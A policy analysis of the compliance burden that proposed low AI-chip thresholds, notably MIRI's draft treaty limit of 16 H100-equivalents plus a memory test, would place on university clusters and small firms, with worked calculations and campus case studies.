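# The compliance burden of low chip-count thresholds on universities, small firms and individuals

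## What low chip-count thresholds would require

A low chip-count threshold is a legal limit on how many AI chips anyone may hold before having to register them and accept monitoring. Proposed limits range from about 8 top-end chips to a few dozen, and no government has adopted one. The limits are part of proposals to halt the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. The most detailed of these proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose researchers expect superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. A limit low enough to satisfy them would also cover owners who have no part in building the leading models, such as university laboratories and small firms.

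An AI chip, also called an accelerator, is a processor suited to training or running AI models. Other chips are usually compared with the H100, a data-centre chip from the American company NVIDIA. A cluster is a group of chips linked closely enough to share one job. NVIDIA's standard servers hold eight chips each, and the companies that build the most capable models link many thousands of chips.

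A model gains its abilities through training, in which chips process large amounts of data and gradually adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters. Researchers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, known as floating-point operations or FLOP. The largest training run a cluster can complete equals its speed in operations per second multiplied by the time it runs. A limit on the speed of unregistered clusters therefore also limits the models that anyone can train unseen in a year or two.

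Proposals of this kind target hardware because software is much harder to control. Chips are expensive physical objects, and a few companies dominate their production. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), most are designed by NVIDIA and manufactured by the Taiwanese firm TSMC, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes.

### Where the proposals draw the line

In November 2025, MIRI published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Post-training, the further training of a finished model, would be limited to 10²³ operations, even for models that predate the treaty. To make these limits enforceable, no one could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents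 (the computing speed of 16 H100 chips) outside a monitored facility.

The draft puts the price of 16 such chips at about $500,000 in 2025, excluding the servers and networking needed to turn them into a cluster. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses a lower price of $25,000 a chip, but with its mark-ups for servers and networking, the whole installation still comes to about $800,000.

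Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI propose making it illegal for individuals to own more than about eight unmonitored H100s, in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They concede that a limit set too low would hamper a few people with interesting projects, who would have to spend at least $270,000 on nine chips before it affected them, but argue that a limit set too high could kill everyone. How persuasive this is depends on how far one shares their estimate of the danger. The argument favours a low limit but does little to settle whether it should be 8, 16 or 40 chips. The book's own treaty text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, uses 16, which a footnote describes as twice the "clearly-safe" limit and probably still safe for some time. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses that negotiators would need to study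 and revise.

Both figures are far below any other proposed threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements, three of which name a computing speed at which regulation begins. MIRI's is the lowest of the three. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would require a licence from 10¹⁷ operations per second, or about 100 H100s, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would require one from 10¹⁸, or about 1,000 H100s. The nearest thing to an official precedent is the American executive order on AI that was in effect from October 2023 to January 2025. Together with the rule proposed to implement it, the order set a reporting threshold for clusters at 10²⁰ operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s.

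### Why sixteen

The figure follows from the training limits. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a coarse format that speeds up training. Scher and colleagues assume that a training job gets half of this theoretical speed out of the hardware, which they call realistic but optimistic. Sixteen chips then deliver

16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second.

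At that rate, a run of 10²² operations takes 7.3 days and a run of 10²⁴ takes two years. With eight chips, both times double. The owner of an unregistered cluster could therefore reach the level where monitoring begins, but would find the prohibited level impractical. The same chip threshold does much less to protect the post-training limit of 10²³ operations, which someone starting from an openly released model could reach in 73 days with 16 chips that nobody had to declare.

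The two-year figure matters only if 10²⁴ operations is the right limit for a ban, and the draft's choice of that limit is open to challenge. The European Union's AI Act applies its extra duties to models above 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 to models above 10²⁶. Companies have trained many models beyond 10²⁴ without a catastrophe. Rahman cites an estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, and 16 H100s would need about 132 years to match it. Compared with models already in use, a limit several times higher would seem to leave ample margin.

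MIRI replies that the margin shrinks over time. In a post explaining the training limits, it cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year, and adds that recent data suggest a faster rate. At the threefold rate, a model as good as GPT-5 would need 10²⁴ operations after a little less than four years, and training it on 16 chips would take two years instead of 132. Nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system would take, so MIRI recommends staying well below the current frontier. It also concedes that a limit set too low would forgo a great deal of value.

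Scher and colleagues observe that the same trend would also require the size of cluster that needs monitoring to fall threefold a year, which would take 16 chips to about five after one year and two after the next. Eventually ordinary consumer computers would be dangerous, and they think that monitoring those might be impossible and would certainly be wrong. They therefore propose also banning research that makes AI training more capable or more efficient. The chip limit can stay at 16 only as long as that ban works, so an owner who thinks the ban can't be enforced has reason to expect a lower limit later.

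Scher and colleagues state that very few individuals own more than 16 H100s and that nobody would exceed that threshold by owning a few old games consoles. They base this on the chips' price and give no count of owners. However, MIRI's own summary of the treaty describes 16 H100-equivalents as about the size of a cluster at a well-funded university lab.

The difficulty of detecting small clusters is a reason not to set the threshold even lower. The authors think inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and below 100 they expect the search to be quite difficult. Koopmanschap and Barten explain why smaller sites are harder to find. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that stands out in satellite images. A site with 100 fits into a 12-metre container, draws about 100 kilowatts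 and sheds its heat through air-conditioning units like those on 43% of American commercial buildings. At the same ratio, 16 chips draw 16 kilowatts, about as much as two home chargers for electric cars. In its post on the training limits, MIRI concedes that a cluster of this size "probably isn't reliably monitorable".

Satellites and power meters are of little use at this scale, so authorities would depend on owners' declarations, sales records and informants. These make it easy to find a university with a purchasing department and a published list of its equipment, but not someone who buys through intermediaries and tells no one. The lower the threshold, the more the regime relies on owners who have no wish to hide, which strengthens its critics' case that the burden would fall on the wrong people.

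### What counts as a covered chip cluster

The draft's legal term for hardware above the line is a covered chip cluster. In the version of November 2025 this meant any set of AI chips, or any networked cluster, with a combined speed greater than 16 H100-equivalents. Chips form a networked cluster if they meet any one of three conditions:

- they are physically in the same place;
- the connections between separate machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second;
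- they are networked to perform workloads together.

According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), the drafters chose 25 gigabits because they wanted a speed slower than the links inside AI data centres but faster than almost any internet connection to a home or an ordinary workplace.

The definition turns on place and connection and makes no mention of ownership. One of the draft's examples of a covered cluster is three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building. Read literally, that would apply equally if the three servers belonged to three research groups on different floors, none of which was over the limit alone. Two such servers hold exactly 16 chips and escape, because the cluster has to exceed the line. (Article V, which sets out the duties, leaves a small gap here: it exempts chips with a capacity of less than 16, so exactly 16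 falls under neither rule.)

The term "AI chip" is also broad, and includes hardware designed for other purposes if it can be effectively repurposed for AI. Scher and colleagues see no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips, and prefer to count the combined speed of any hardware an owner could configure to train or run models. They leave a more precise definition to an annex that does not yet exist.

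In April 2026 MIRI added a second test, after Rahman's simulations of training spread across many small sites suggested that hardware with a lot of memory could stay under the first test's limit. The rules now cover any cluster that exceeds the original limit or has more than 1,280 gigabytes (GB) of accelerator memory, the memory attached to the AI chips. That is the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI's announcement refers to high-bandwidth memory, the expensive stacked type found on data-centre chips, but the definition uses the term "accelerator memory", which could also include the cheaper memory on graphics cards. The draft does not resolve this difference, which could determine whether the rules cover someone who owns a room full of graphics cards.

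To apply the speed test to a chip other than the H100, one needs its total processing performance (TPP), a measure borrowed from American export rules. TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The H100 performs 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 990 × 16 = 15,840, and 16 of them total 253,440. (The current text of the draft uses 989 trillion, which gives 253,184. The difference changes none of the counts below.) The number of chips that reaches the line is the lower of two results:

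- 253,440 divided by the chip's TPP;
- 1,280 GB divided by the chip's memory.

The H200, a later NVIDIA chip, reaches the memory limit with fewer chips than the speed limit. It computes at the same speed as the H100, so 16 of them exactly meet the speed limit, but each has 141 GB of memory compared with the H100's 80 GB. Nine H200s have 1,269 GB, which is under the memory limit, and ten have 1,410 GB, which exceeds it. The table applies the method to some other data-centre chips, using speeds and memory sizes from Rahman for all except the H200.

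| Chip | TPP | Memory (GB) | Most chips within the speed limit | Most chips within the memory limit | Most chips without registration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 (80 GB) | 4,992 | 80 | 50 | 16 | 16 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 15,840 | 80 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| NVIDIA H200 | 15,840 | 141 | 16 | 9 | 9 |
| NVIDIA GH200 | 15,840 | 144 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| NVIDIA Blackwell, as in the GB200 NVL72 | 36,000 | 192 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
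| Google TPU v6e | 14,688 | 32 | 17 | 40 | 17 |

The memory test most affects owners of old equipment. Someone with 50 A100s, a chip from 2020, was not covered by the rules in November 2025 but was well within their scope five months later. The usual description of the limit as "16 chips" is now misleading for new equipment, because a single server with eight Blackwell chips exceeds both limits.

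Rahman considers the added burden minimal because research workstations with four to eight chips and NVIDIA's eight-chip servers, which he puts at 640 GB, stay well below the threshold. This is no longer true for the Blackwell generation, though it was for the H100. He also writes that only clusters with 4,000 GB or more would have to register, which is inconsistent with the 1,280 GB limit that he recommends and MIRI adopted.

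### Duties above the line

Article V of the draft requires each state to ensure that every covered chip cluster on its territory is in a facility declared to the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's inspectorate, and open to physical inspection. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach each facility within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. States have 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to locate and list these clusters and bring them into declared facilities, which the draft calls consolidation. If there are still too many sites to watch, the inspectorate can demand that a state merge them further.

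Within the same 120 days, each state must file a register listing the chips' location, type, quantity and serial numbers and the connections between them, and must update it at least every 90 days. A planned transfer of chips, even within one country, requires 14 days' notice and the inspectorate's approval, and inspectors may attend. The version published with Yudkowsky and Soares's book also requires the inspectorate to authorise transfers, with a presumption of approval for those within or between member states. Broken and surplus chips count as working ones until the inspectorate certifies that they were destroyed under supervision. Owners may not sell parts from them without permission.

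Some of this wording seems broader than intended. The paragraph on transfers covers "any planned transfer of AI chips", with no minimum number, so it would apply to the resale of a single card. Under the accompanying notes, however, states need only make reasonable efforts to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent, and the draft does not require every loose chip to be registered. A national legislature would have to choose between these readings, and its choice would determine whether a laboratory that replaces a few chips each year could buy them as usual or would have to wait two weeks and obtain international approval.

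Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership, and be inspected there. Smaller clusters might have to move. Scher and colleagues propose moving their chips to a larger facility and letting the owners use them remotely, which they do not consider too burdensome because cloud customers already work this way. The comparison fits best when an owner already works over a network. However, cloud customers chose the arrangement and can leave it, and owners who bought hardware to keep sensitive data on their own premises could no longer do so. Scher and colleagues mention that the US government might use eminent domain, its power to take private property for public purposes in return for compensation.

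Once chips are in a declared facility, their use is checked continuously. The book's version of the treaty lists methods including resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and rerunning an owner's declared jobs to see whether the results match. If the inspectorate cannot establish what the chips are doing, the chips must be switched off. Among training runs, only those above 10²² operations, which 16 H100s can complete in a week, need both written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and a prior report containing all the training code and data.

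The state files the register, and Article V contains no form, fee or deadline for the people whose chips appear in it. Scher and colleagues note only that states can legally require owners to report clusters above the limit, and can check the answers against sales records and interviews with technicians. National law would determine whether an owner faces a one-page online declaration or a licence with annual audits. Any estimate of the paperwork therefore has to come from comparable registers. The draft specifies only the heavier burdens of moving the chips and working under inspection.

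Owners below the threshold do not have to register their chips, but they may not combine or network them into a covered cluster, rotate them among sites to evade monitoring, or use them for prohibited training. States may not break up clusters to escape the rules. The head of the inspectorate can change the size of a covered cluster immediately if delay would pose a security risk. The change lasts thirty days unless the treaty's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approves it for longer. Scher and colleagues name 8 H100-equivalents as a possible later threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, also lists a lower threshold as a possible response to better methods of training across scattered sites, but warns that it would make tracking harder and more intrusive.

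The draft discusses one concession on timing, under which states could begin with data centres of more than 100,000 chips in the first 10 days, turn to those above 10,000 in the next 30, and work down from there. This would give the smallest owners the longest notice, but Scher and colleagues note that a slower start also allows more time to hide chips. Their text keeps a single deadline of 120 days for all owners, from national laboratories to university departments.

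## University computing clusters

University researchers who train AI models mostly use a handful of chips at a time, far fewer than a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would allow. But the chips usually belong to a cluster that the university runs for hundreds of people, and most such clusters exceed the limit. Most large research universities would therefore have to register, and the requirement would affect individual researchers mainly through the clusters they share.

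### What researchers use

The most recent figures come from research on language processing, the field behind today's chatbots. In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) recorded the type and number of GPUs, the kind of AI chip most universities own, that researchers reported using in 13,921 papers from three leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. They multiplied the number of chips by the theoretical speed of each and kept the largest set-up in each paper. The median rose from about 91 trillion operations per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, which is the speed of four A100s, or about 1.3 H100-equivalents. Four A100s have at most 320 GB of memory, a quarter of what the memory test allows.

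Of the 2025 papers that gave a chip count, 35.9% used one or two chips and 11.7% used nine or more. The share above the threshold is probably smaller than 11.7%, because A100s were the most common type and 16 of them are within both limits. The data also include papers from companies, which reported larger set-ups. But only about 49% of the 2025 papers stated both the model and the number of chips, so some large users may be missing. Chen and colleagues found that the type of organisation added little to predictions of who reported these details once they had allowed for year, conference and topic.

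*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), an older survey, found similar access to chips. In April 2024 it surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions about the hardware they could use for a single project. They typically had four chips for some days at a time, and the best equipped had 8 to 16. The sample was small, the researchers recruited it by word of mouth and social media, and the answers predate the Blackwell generation. The survey is still useful as history, since its typical four chips match the 2025 median.

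Supporters of a low threshold could also point out that hardware explains little of a paper's influence. Between 2020 and 2023, the fifth of papers that used the most computing power accounted for 84% to 90% of the computing power reported, but only 27% to 32% of citations. Chen and colleagues estimate that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a rise of 3.5 percentile points in a paper's citation ranking. However, these comparisons cover only the experiments that researchers managed to run. Two-thirds of the academics surveyed by Khandelwal and colleagues rated their satisfaction with their institution's hardware at three out of five or lower, and most respondents wanted to run more expensive experiments than they could.

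### What institutions own

*Final Report of the 2024 NSF Workshop on Envisioning National Resources* (Gil and Jha, 2024) describes two main sources of chips for researchers on campus: workstations and small clusters that professors buy with their own grants, and shared campus machines that typically have a few hundred data-centre chips. Two hundred A100s are equivalent to 63 H100s, so a typical shared machine is several times over the threshold.

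In *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia*, Kitaeff, Betbeder-Matibet and colleagues (2025) surveyed eight universities and the national science agency, CSIRO, in October 2024. They report a total of 2,241 GPUs, although their figures for the nine organisations add up to 2,219. More than 6,000 researchers used these clusters, or roughly three for every GPU.

The table below applies both tests to the nine organisations, assuming that each organisation's chips are in one place or networked together. Where the survey lists several models without the number of each, the figure in the memory column is calculated as if every chip were the model with the least memory, so the true figure must be higher.

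| Organisation | Chips | H100-equivalents (limit 16) | Memory in GB (limit 1,280) | Limits exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIRO | 444 H100 | 444 | at least 35,520 | both |
| Melbourne | 408, of which 80% A100 | about 167 | at least 18,000 | both |
| Adelaide | 200 A100 (40 GB) | 63 | 8,000 | both |
| Monash | 490, mixed | depends on the mix | at least 3,900 | memory, perhaps speed |
| Swinburne | 300, mixed | depends on the mix | at least 3,600 | memory, perhaps speed |
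| New South Wales | 117, mixed | depends on the mix | at least 1,870 | memory, perhaps speed |
| Queensland | 114, mixed | depends on the mix | at least 1,820 | memory, perhaps speed |
| Sydney | 108 V100 | 13.6 | 1,728 or 3,456 | memory only |
| Western Australia | 38, mixed | at most 12 | depends on the mix | perhaps memory |

At least eight of the nine exceed the memory limit. The ninth, the University of Western Australia, would also exceed it if its 38 chips averaged more than about 34 GB each. It could not exceed the speed limit, because even if all 38 were A100s, the fastest chips on its list, they would total only 12 H100-equivalents.

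Sydney's cluster shows how much the memory test matters for old equipment. The university had 108 V100s, a chip NVIDIA introduced in 2017. Each performs about 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,000. Together they had a TPP of 216,000, or 13.6 H100-equivalents, and the university would have had nothing to register under the rules of November 2025. But each V100 had either 16 or 32 GB of memory, and 108 chips of either version exceed the memory test's limit of 1,280 GB.

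The University of Sydney decommissioned that cluster, called Artemis, in 2025, according to its *Farewell to Artemis* (2026). Under MIRI's draft, the retired chips would still have counted as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction. The university was also already preparing a replacement. The Sydney Informatics Hub's *Introduction to the DGX Cluster* describes a new system built from NVIDIA's own AI servers, which the hub expected to open in October 2025. A single server of the newest eight-chip type would put the university over the threshold again.

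*An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (Roth and Posner, 2026) found 87 computing clusters at 63 of 102 German institutions that offer computer science degrees. Of the 64 universities, 55 had at least one cluster, compared with only 8 of the 38 universities of applied sciences, which focus more on teaching. The count doesn't show how many clusters exceed a limit on AI chips, because Roth and Posner measured size by the number of CPU cores. Fifteen clusters consist mainly of GPUs, and five of those are among the 500 fastest supercomputers in the world, which puts them well above the limit.

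American universities vary more widely. The University of Texas at Austin is at the top end, with more than 5,000 advanced NVIDIA chips, according to its *UT Eclipses 5,000 GPUs To Increase Dominance in Open-Source AI*. More than 4,000 of them are Blackwell chips, which equal about 9,000 H100s. The Kempner Institute's *Kempner AI Cluster* lists 1,144 chips at Harvard, and the H100s and H200s among them equal 808 H100s, about fifty times the limit. Any threshold from 8 to a few dozen chips would cover institutions like these, but they have specialised staff who could do the paperwork.

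The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill is much nearer the threshold. Its Sycamore cluster had seven servers with four H100s each in August 2025, or 28 chips with about 2,240 GB of memory in total, according to UNC Research Computing's *GPUs in Sycamore* (2025). Only two of the servers had the fast connections needed to work on one job, so nobody could use more than eight chips together. The cluster would still be covered, because the draft counts chips that are in the same place even if they can't work together. A training run at the prohibited level would take a cluster of that size about four years.

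It is unclear how many universities are in North Carolina's position. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 50 leading institutions but left out clusters that had neither 100 GPUs nor a speed of 100 trillion operations per second. Smaller colleges may have nothing to register. A professor at an American liberal arts college told Khandelwal and colleagues that the whole institution had four gaming cards in a desktop computer.

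### Counting chips on a campus

A central computing office knows what it owns, but compliance is harder in a building where several research groups have each bought a server, because the draft would count their chips together. Under the memory test, even modest older hardware can then require registration. Three groups with eight A100s each would have only 7.6 H100-equivalents in total, but up to 1,920 GB of memory. When the third group's server arrived, the first two groups would also have to register, even though their own work had not changed.

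Gil and Jha report that many AI groups run their own clusters and leave the administration to graduate students, who replace failed parts and update software instead of doing research. A university that wanted to comply would first have to find all these machines, probably from purchase records, and then keep the list up to date as students moved hardware around. The draft's bandwidth test could also count machines in different buildings as one cluster. If three servers are in separate buildings and each pair is linked at 10 gigabits per second, the links total 30, which is above the limit of 25.

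Someone on campus would then have to be responsible for the information in the state's register. The draft leaves that choice to national law, and many campuses have several candidates. At North Carolina, the manufacturer Lenovo supplied the 28 H100s under a free trial, the university operates them, and professors can buy more servers to add to the cluster. Shu and colleagues call shared clusters of faculty-owned machines "condominium" arrangements and describe them as a usual part of American campus computing. The operator seems the best choice because its staff know the serial numbers and the network, but it cannot easily vouch for what professors do with their own machines.

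Universities would also have difficulty because their clusters mix AI chips with ordinary processors by design. Under the draft, states should avoid keeping AI chips in declared facilities alongside other computers, except those that support the chips, so that inspectors can more easily tell what the chips are doing. The nine Australian organisations have about 112,000 ordinary processor cores as well as their GPUs, often sharing storage and a single job queue. At the University of New South Wales, the statistics language R accounts for 20% of use and the engineering package Matlab for 16.5%. A university would need to duplicate storage and networks to separate the two kinds of hardware. If it left them together, monitoring would cover a good deal of chemistry and statistics work.

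Scher and colleagues write that separation is not strictly necessary and that its inconvenience could outweigh the trouble of checking a mixed data centre. That seems right for universities, and the final text of an agreement could drop the separation clause without much loss.

### Moving the machines

The largest change for a small university cluster would be moving to a bigger facility, which Scher and colleagues defend by comparing it with cloud computing. There is a good deal of evidence for this comparison at universities. Most people who use a campus cluster never see it, since they log in over the network and queue their jobs. According to Kitaeff and colleagues, five of the nine Australian organisations already use commercial data centres or managed services. The largest part of Austin's hardware, the Horizon supercomputer, is going into a commercial data centre in Round Rock.

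The closest parallel is a shared data centre in Holyoke, Massachusetts. Five research universities, including Harvard and MIT, built it in 2012 and keep research computers there, and Yale joined in 2024. Under an agreement announced in *URI partners with the Massachusetts Green HPC Center* (2021), the University of Rhode Island could install its own hardware in Holyoke and operate it jointly with the University of Massachusetts Amherst. This is close to the draft's arrangement, in which owners keep their chips but house them in someone else's building. Worcester Polytechnic Institute later joined because its growing use of GPUs and other processors had limited its room to expand, according to WPI's *Massachusetts Green High Performance Computer Center Facility*. A larger facility elsewhere is an advantage for a university that has run out of space or electricity.

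Sydney went further when it closed Artemis, and sent its researchers to machines owned by other organisations. The Pawsey Supercomputing Research Centre announced in *University of Sydney Granted Dedicated Access to Australia's Setonix Supercomputer* (2025) that Sydney's researchers would receive 20 million computing hours a year on a machine in Perth, on the other side of the continent. Sydney allowed 182 days for the move, from the last day for new projects on 28 February 2025 to the shutdown on 29 August, according to the university's *Artemis HPC documentation*. The draft allows 120 days for every cluster in a country, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the receiving facilities might first have to build more capacity.

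All these universities chose to move, however, and four of the nine Australian organisations have chosen to keep their machines on their own premises. Some of their likely reasons would matter less under the draft than critics might suppose, but others are a real obstacle.

Owning hardware saves universities money, but only part of that saving depends on keeping it on campus. Khandelwal and colleagues put the price of a server with eight A100s at under $200,000, compared with about $650,000 to reserve the same machine from Amazon for five years. In their survey, 85% of the academics had no budget for cloud computing. A rule that forced universities to rent would be very expensive for them. Moving their own chips off campus would preserve much of the saving, but it would add transport costs and any hosting fees, and the draft does not specify who would pay these.

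Gil and Jha found that research groups also like to own machines because nobody else can be ahead of them in the queue. Delays matter because AI researchers publish mainly at conferences with fixed deadlines, and one academic in the 2024 survey reported waits of two to three days for shared chips. A group that moved its server to another building and kept exclusive use of it would still have no queue. But it would face a new risk, because the inspectorate could order its chips switched off if it couldn't establish what they were doing, even in the week before a deadline.

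Some researchers need control of the machine itself, for example to test new operating systems or networks. Remote access can provide a surprising amount of this control. Red Hat Research's *MOC A driving innovation and advancing AI* (2024) describes shared services in Massachusetts that give systems researchers access to the lowest layers of software and hardware. Monitoring this work under the draft would be difficult, because a researcher who can replace the lowest layers of software may also be able to change what a monitoring program reports. Inspectors would therefore have to rely on physical measurements, such as power and network traffic, or restrict the research.

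Relocation is hardest for work that depends on its surroundings. Gil and Jha note that much AI research takes place in interactive settings or physical environments. A robot that has to react quickly may not be able to wait for an answer from a distant data centre. Kitaeff and colleagues write that some projects don't suit Australia's national supercomputers because they need interactive computing or special software, or because rules restrict where their data may be kept. They add that Melbourne's cluster benefits from being close to the university's own data. A robotics group could keep a few chips in its laboratory and stay below the limit, as long as other groups' chips in the building did not count towards its total.

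### Confidential data, inspectors and teaching

Hospitals and companies often give universities data on the condition that few people see the data. The draft's strongest data-access requirement applies only to training runs above 10²² operations, which must be reported in advance. Inspectors get supervised access to the training data for these runs, and the inspectorate can refuse permission for a run if that access is insufficient.

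Few academic projects would reach the 10²² operations that trigger a report. Four A100s, the median set-up in 2025, would need about six months at half their theoretical speed to perform that many. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that they could train Pythia-1B, a small language model, in 18 days on four A100s. Even at full theoretical speed, the chips would perform about 2 × 10²¹ operations in that time, a fifth of the threshold. A medical school that trained a large model on hospital records could cross it.

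For projects that cross the threshold, Scher and colleagues propose safeguards to protect material including health records, personal information, trade secrets and classified data. Inspectors would read data at the training site or through an approved secure system, a log would record their access, and they could not take data or storage devices away. These rules reduce the risk of a leak, but they do not by themselves give a university permission to show the data to inspectors. If a hospital's agreement with a university names the people who may see patient records, the university would need a new agreement, or a law that overrode the old one, to let inspectors see them.

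Inspectors who check a smaller job on a covered cluster by running it again need the data it used, including any patient records. Measuring electricity use and network traffic would expose much less, so the effect on confidentiality depends heavily on which methods the inspectorate adopts for small sites.

Some sensitive research now takes place outside the shared cluster. Sydney told users of Artemis to keep its most protected class of data on a more secure platform. Gil and Jha report that researchers find protected datasets very hard to share between institutions, which severely limits their use in AI research. A secure system with only a few chips might be small enough to be exempt. But if it were in the same building as the main cluster, the university would have to register it and might have to move it to a facility that inspectors could enter.

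The inspectors would be unfamiliar on most campuses. Some universities already admit safety inspectors and auditors to their laboratories, but the largest permitted training runs would bring both American and Chinese officials to the site. An American university with defence contracts might well object to Chinese officials in its machine room, and a Chinese university might well object to American ones. Relocation would ease this problem, because inspectors would visit the host instead of the campus.

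Teaching needs little computing power, and a course can usually manage with hardware below the threshold. But a regime could add another approval for the use of machines that students already struggle to access. In Germany, Roth and Posner found documented teaching use for only 20 of the 87 clusters. For 49 clusters, users had to apply through a research project. Two institutions, Paderborn and Fulda, give students access to systems retired from research. If such systems contained AI chips, they would stay on the register, and the university would need approval to transfer them to another site.

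Consolidation could also help students. Gil and Jha consider maintaining a group's cluster a serious burden on graduate students that teaches them little of value. They recommend that universities buy and share local AI hardware, with professional staff to run it. A university that followed this advice would have most of its chips in one well-documented place, which is also what a register requires. Professors might not welcome this, since many of them bought their own machines to avoid sharing.

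### What compliance might cost

No university has had to comply with a chip register, so the burden is uncertain, but staff numbers give some idea of where it would be greatest. The Australian clusters have between three and ten full-time computing staff each. If inventories, notices and inspections took a tenth of one full-time post, they would use 1% of staff time at Queensland, which has ten people, and more than 3% at Western Australia, which has three. The true burden could be several times larger or smaller, but any fixed requirement would take a greater share of a small team's time.

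*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) describes the same pattern in the administration of research grants. Where a university has few support staff, professors do the budgets, reports and compliance themselves, often on top of heavy teaching. The paper draws partly on Allen and Taufer's own experience and does not measure the hours involved, but it does show that universities start with unequal resources. The median leading American research university spent $14.9 million a year on computing research, compared with $6.1 million in states that receive special federal help to become more competitive.

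American regulation of dangerous pathogens offers some evidence of how laboratories behave under stricter rules. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress tightened the rules on "select agents", the organisms and toxins that could serve as weapons. Laboratories that hold them must register with the federal government, keep inventories and admit inspectors, and their staff must pass security checks. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on Select Agent Research in the United States* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) compares publications on anthrax and Ebola from before and after the change.

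The number of papers and authors grew after 2002, and research did not become concentrated in a few institutions. But author turnover increased, which did not happen among researchers studying a bacterium used as a control. Each paper also cost roughly two to five times as much funding as before.

These figures need careful interpretation because the government greatly increased its biodefence spending in the same years. The new money probably explains much of the growth in papers, and some of it may have gone into buildings and equipment that did not lead to papers right away, which would make the rules look more burdensome than they were. A chip register would be less burdensome in one respect, since MIRI's draft does not require security checks for everyone who uses a cluster. But it would come without a comparable rise in funding, so a small computing department would have to pay for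 compliance from its existing budget.

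## Startups and other firms with a few servers

A firm can reach the threshold by buying one machine, whereas a university usually reaches it through a cluster that hundreds of people share. Whether the firm would have to register depends on which generation of chip it buys and whether it owns or rents its hardware. Registering would probably cost a firm with one server about as much as a firm with a hundred, so a low threshold would burden small owners most relative to their size.

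### One purchase

Two servers with eight H100s each are exactly at the limit and do not have to be registered, but one server with eight B200s, which are from the next generation (Blackwell), exceeds both limits.

NVIDIA's specifications give this server a speed of 36,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips some calculations involving zeros. The draft counts speed without sparsity, which is half as high, at 18,000 trillion. That gives a TPP of 18,000 × 16 = 288,000, or 18.2 H100-equivalents. The table applies the same method to other eight-chip servers, including those with Rubin chips. Rubin chips are just entering full production, and their specifications are preliminary.

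| Hardware | H100-equivalents, 16-bit numbers | H100-equivalents, format with the highest TPP | Memory (GB) | Limits exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two H100 servers | 16 | 16 | 1,280 | none |
| One H200 server | 8 | 8 | 1,128 | none |
| One B200 server | 18.2 | 18.2 | 1,440 | both |
| One B300 server | 18.2 | 27.3 | about 2,100 | both |
| One Rubin server | about 32 | about 71 | about 2,300 | both |

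The two middle columns differ because the newest chips have gained most of their speed on short number formats. On an H100, halving the length of the numbers doubles the speed, so TPP is the same for both formats. A Rubin chip is more than four times as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. MIRI's draft gives the TPP formula but doesn't specify a number format. A firm could keep three Rubin chips unregistered if the authorities used the 16-bit speed, but only one if they used the 8-bit speed.

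Supporters of a low threshold can reasonably reply that a single server is now a powerful machine. At half its theoretical 8-bit speed, a B200 server would take about 21 months to perform the 10²⁴ operations at which the draft bans training, and a Rubin server would take about five and a half months. If 10²⁴ operations is the right limit for a ban, an inspectorate would have good reason to want to know where each of these servers is.

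The number of chips is a poor guide to who would have to register. *Introducing Cluster Efficiency to LLM Serving* (2026) describes the Galaxy, a machine from the chip designer Tenstorrent with 32 chips at about $5,000 each. Together, the chips have 1,024 GB of memory and a peak 8-bit speed of about 10.7 H100-equivalents. A firm could buy one Galaxy for about $160,000 without having to register it, but two in the same building would exceed both limits.

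### Firms that rent and firms that own

A firm that rents all its computing would have no chips to register, because the cloud provider owns the chips and its data centre would be on the register. The number of small firms affected therefore depends largely on how many have bought their own servers, and much less data is available on them than on large owners.

Pilz, Rahman and colleagues list more than 500 large installations in *GPU Clusters*. They estimate that companies' share of global AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, and that cloud providers and AI laboratories own most of the largest AI machines. But their database covers only 10–20% of total cluster capacity, and they compiled it mainly from research papers, news articles and company announcements, where a hospital that bought one server would be unlikely to appear.

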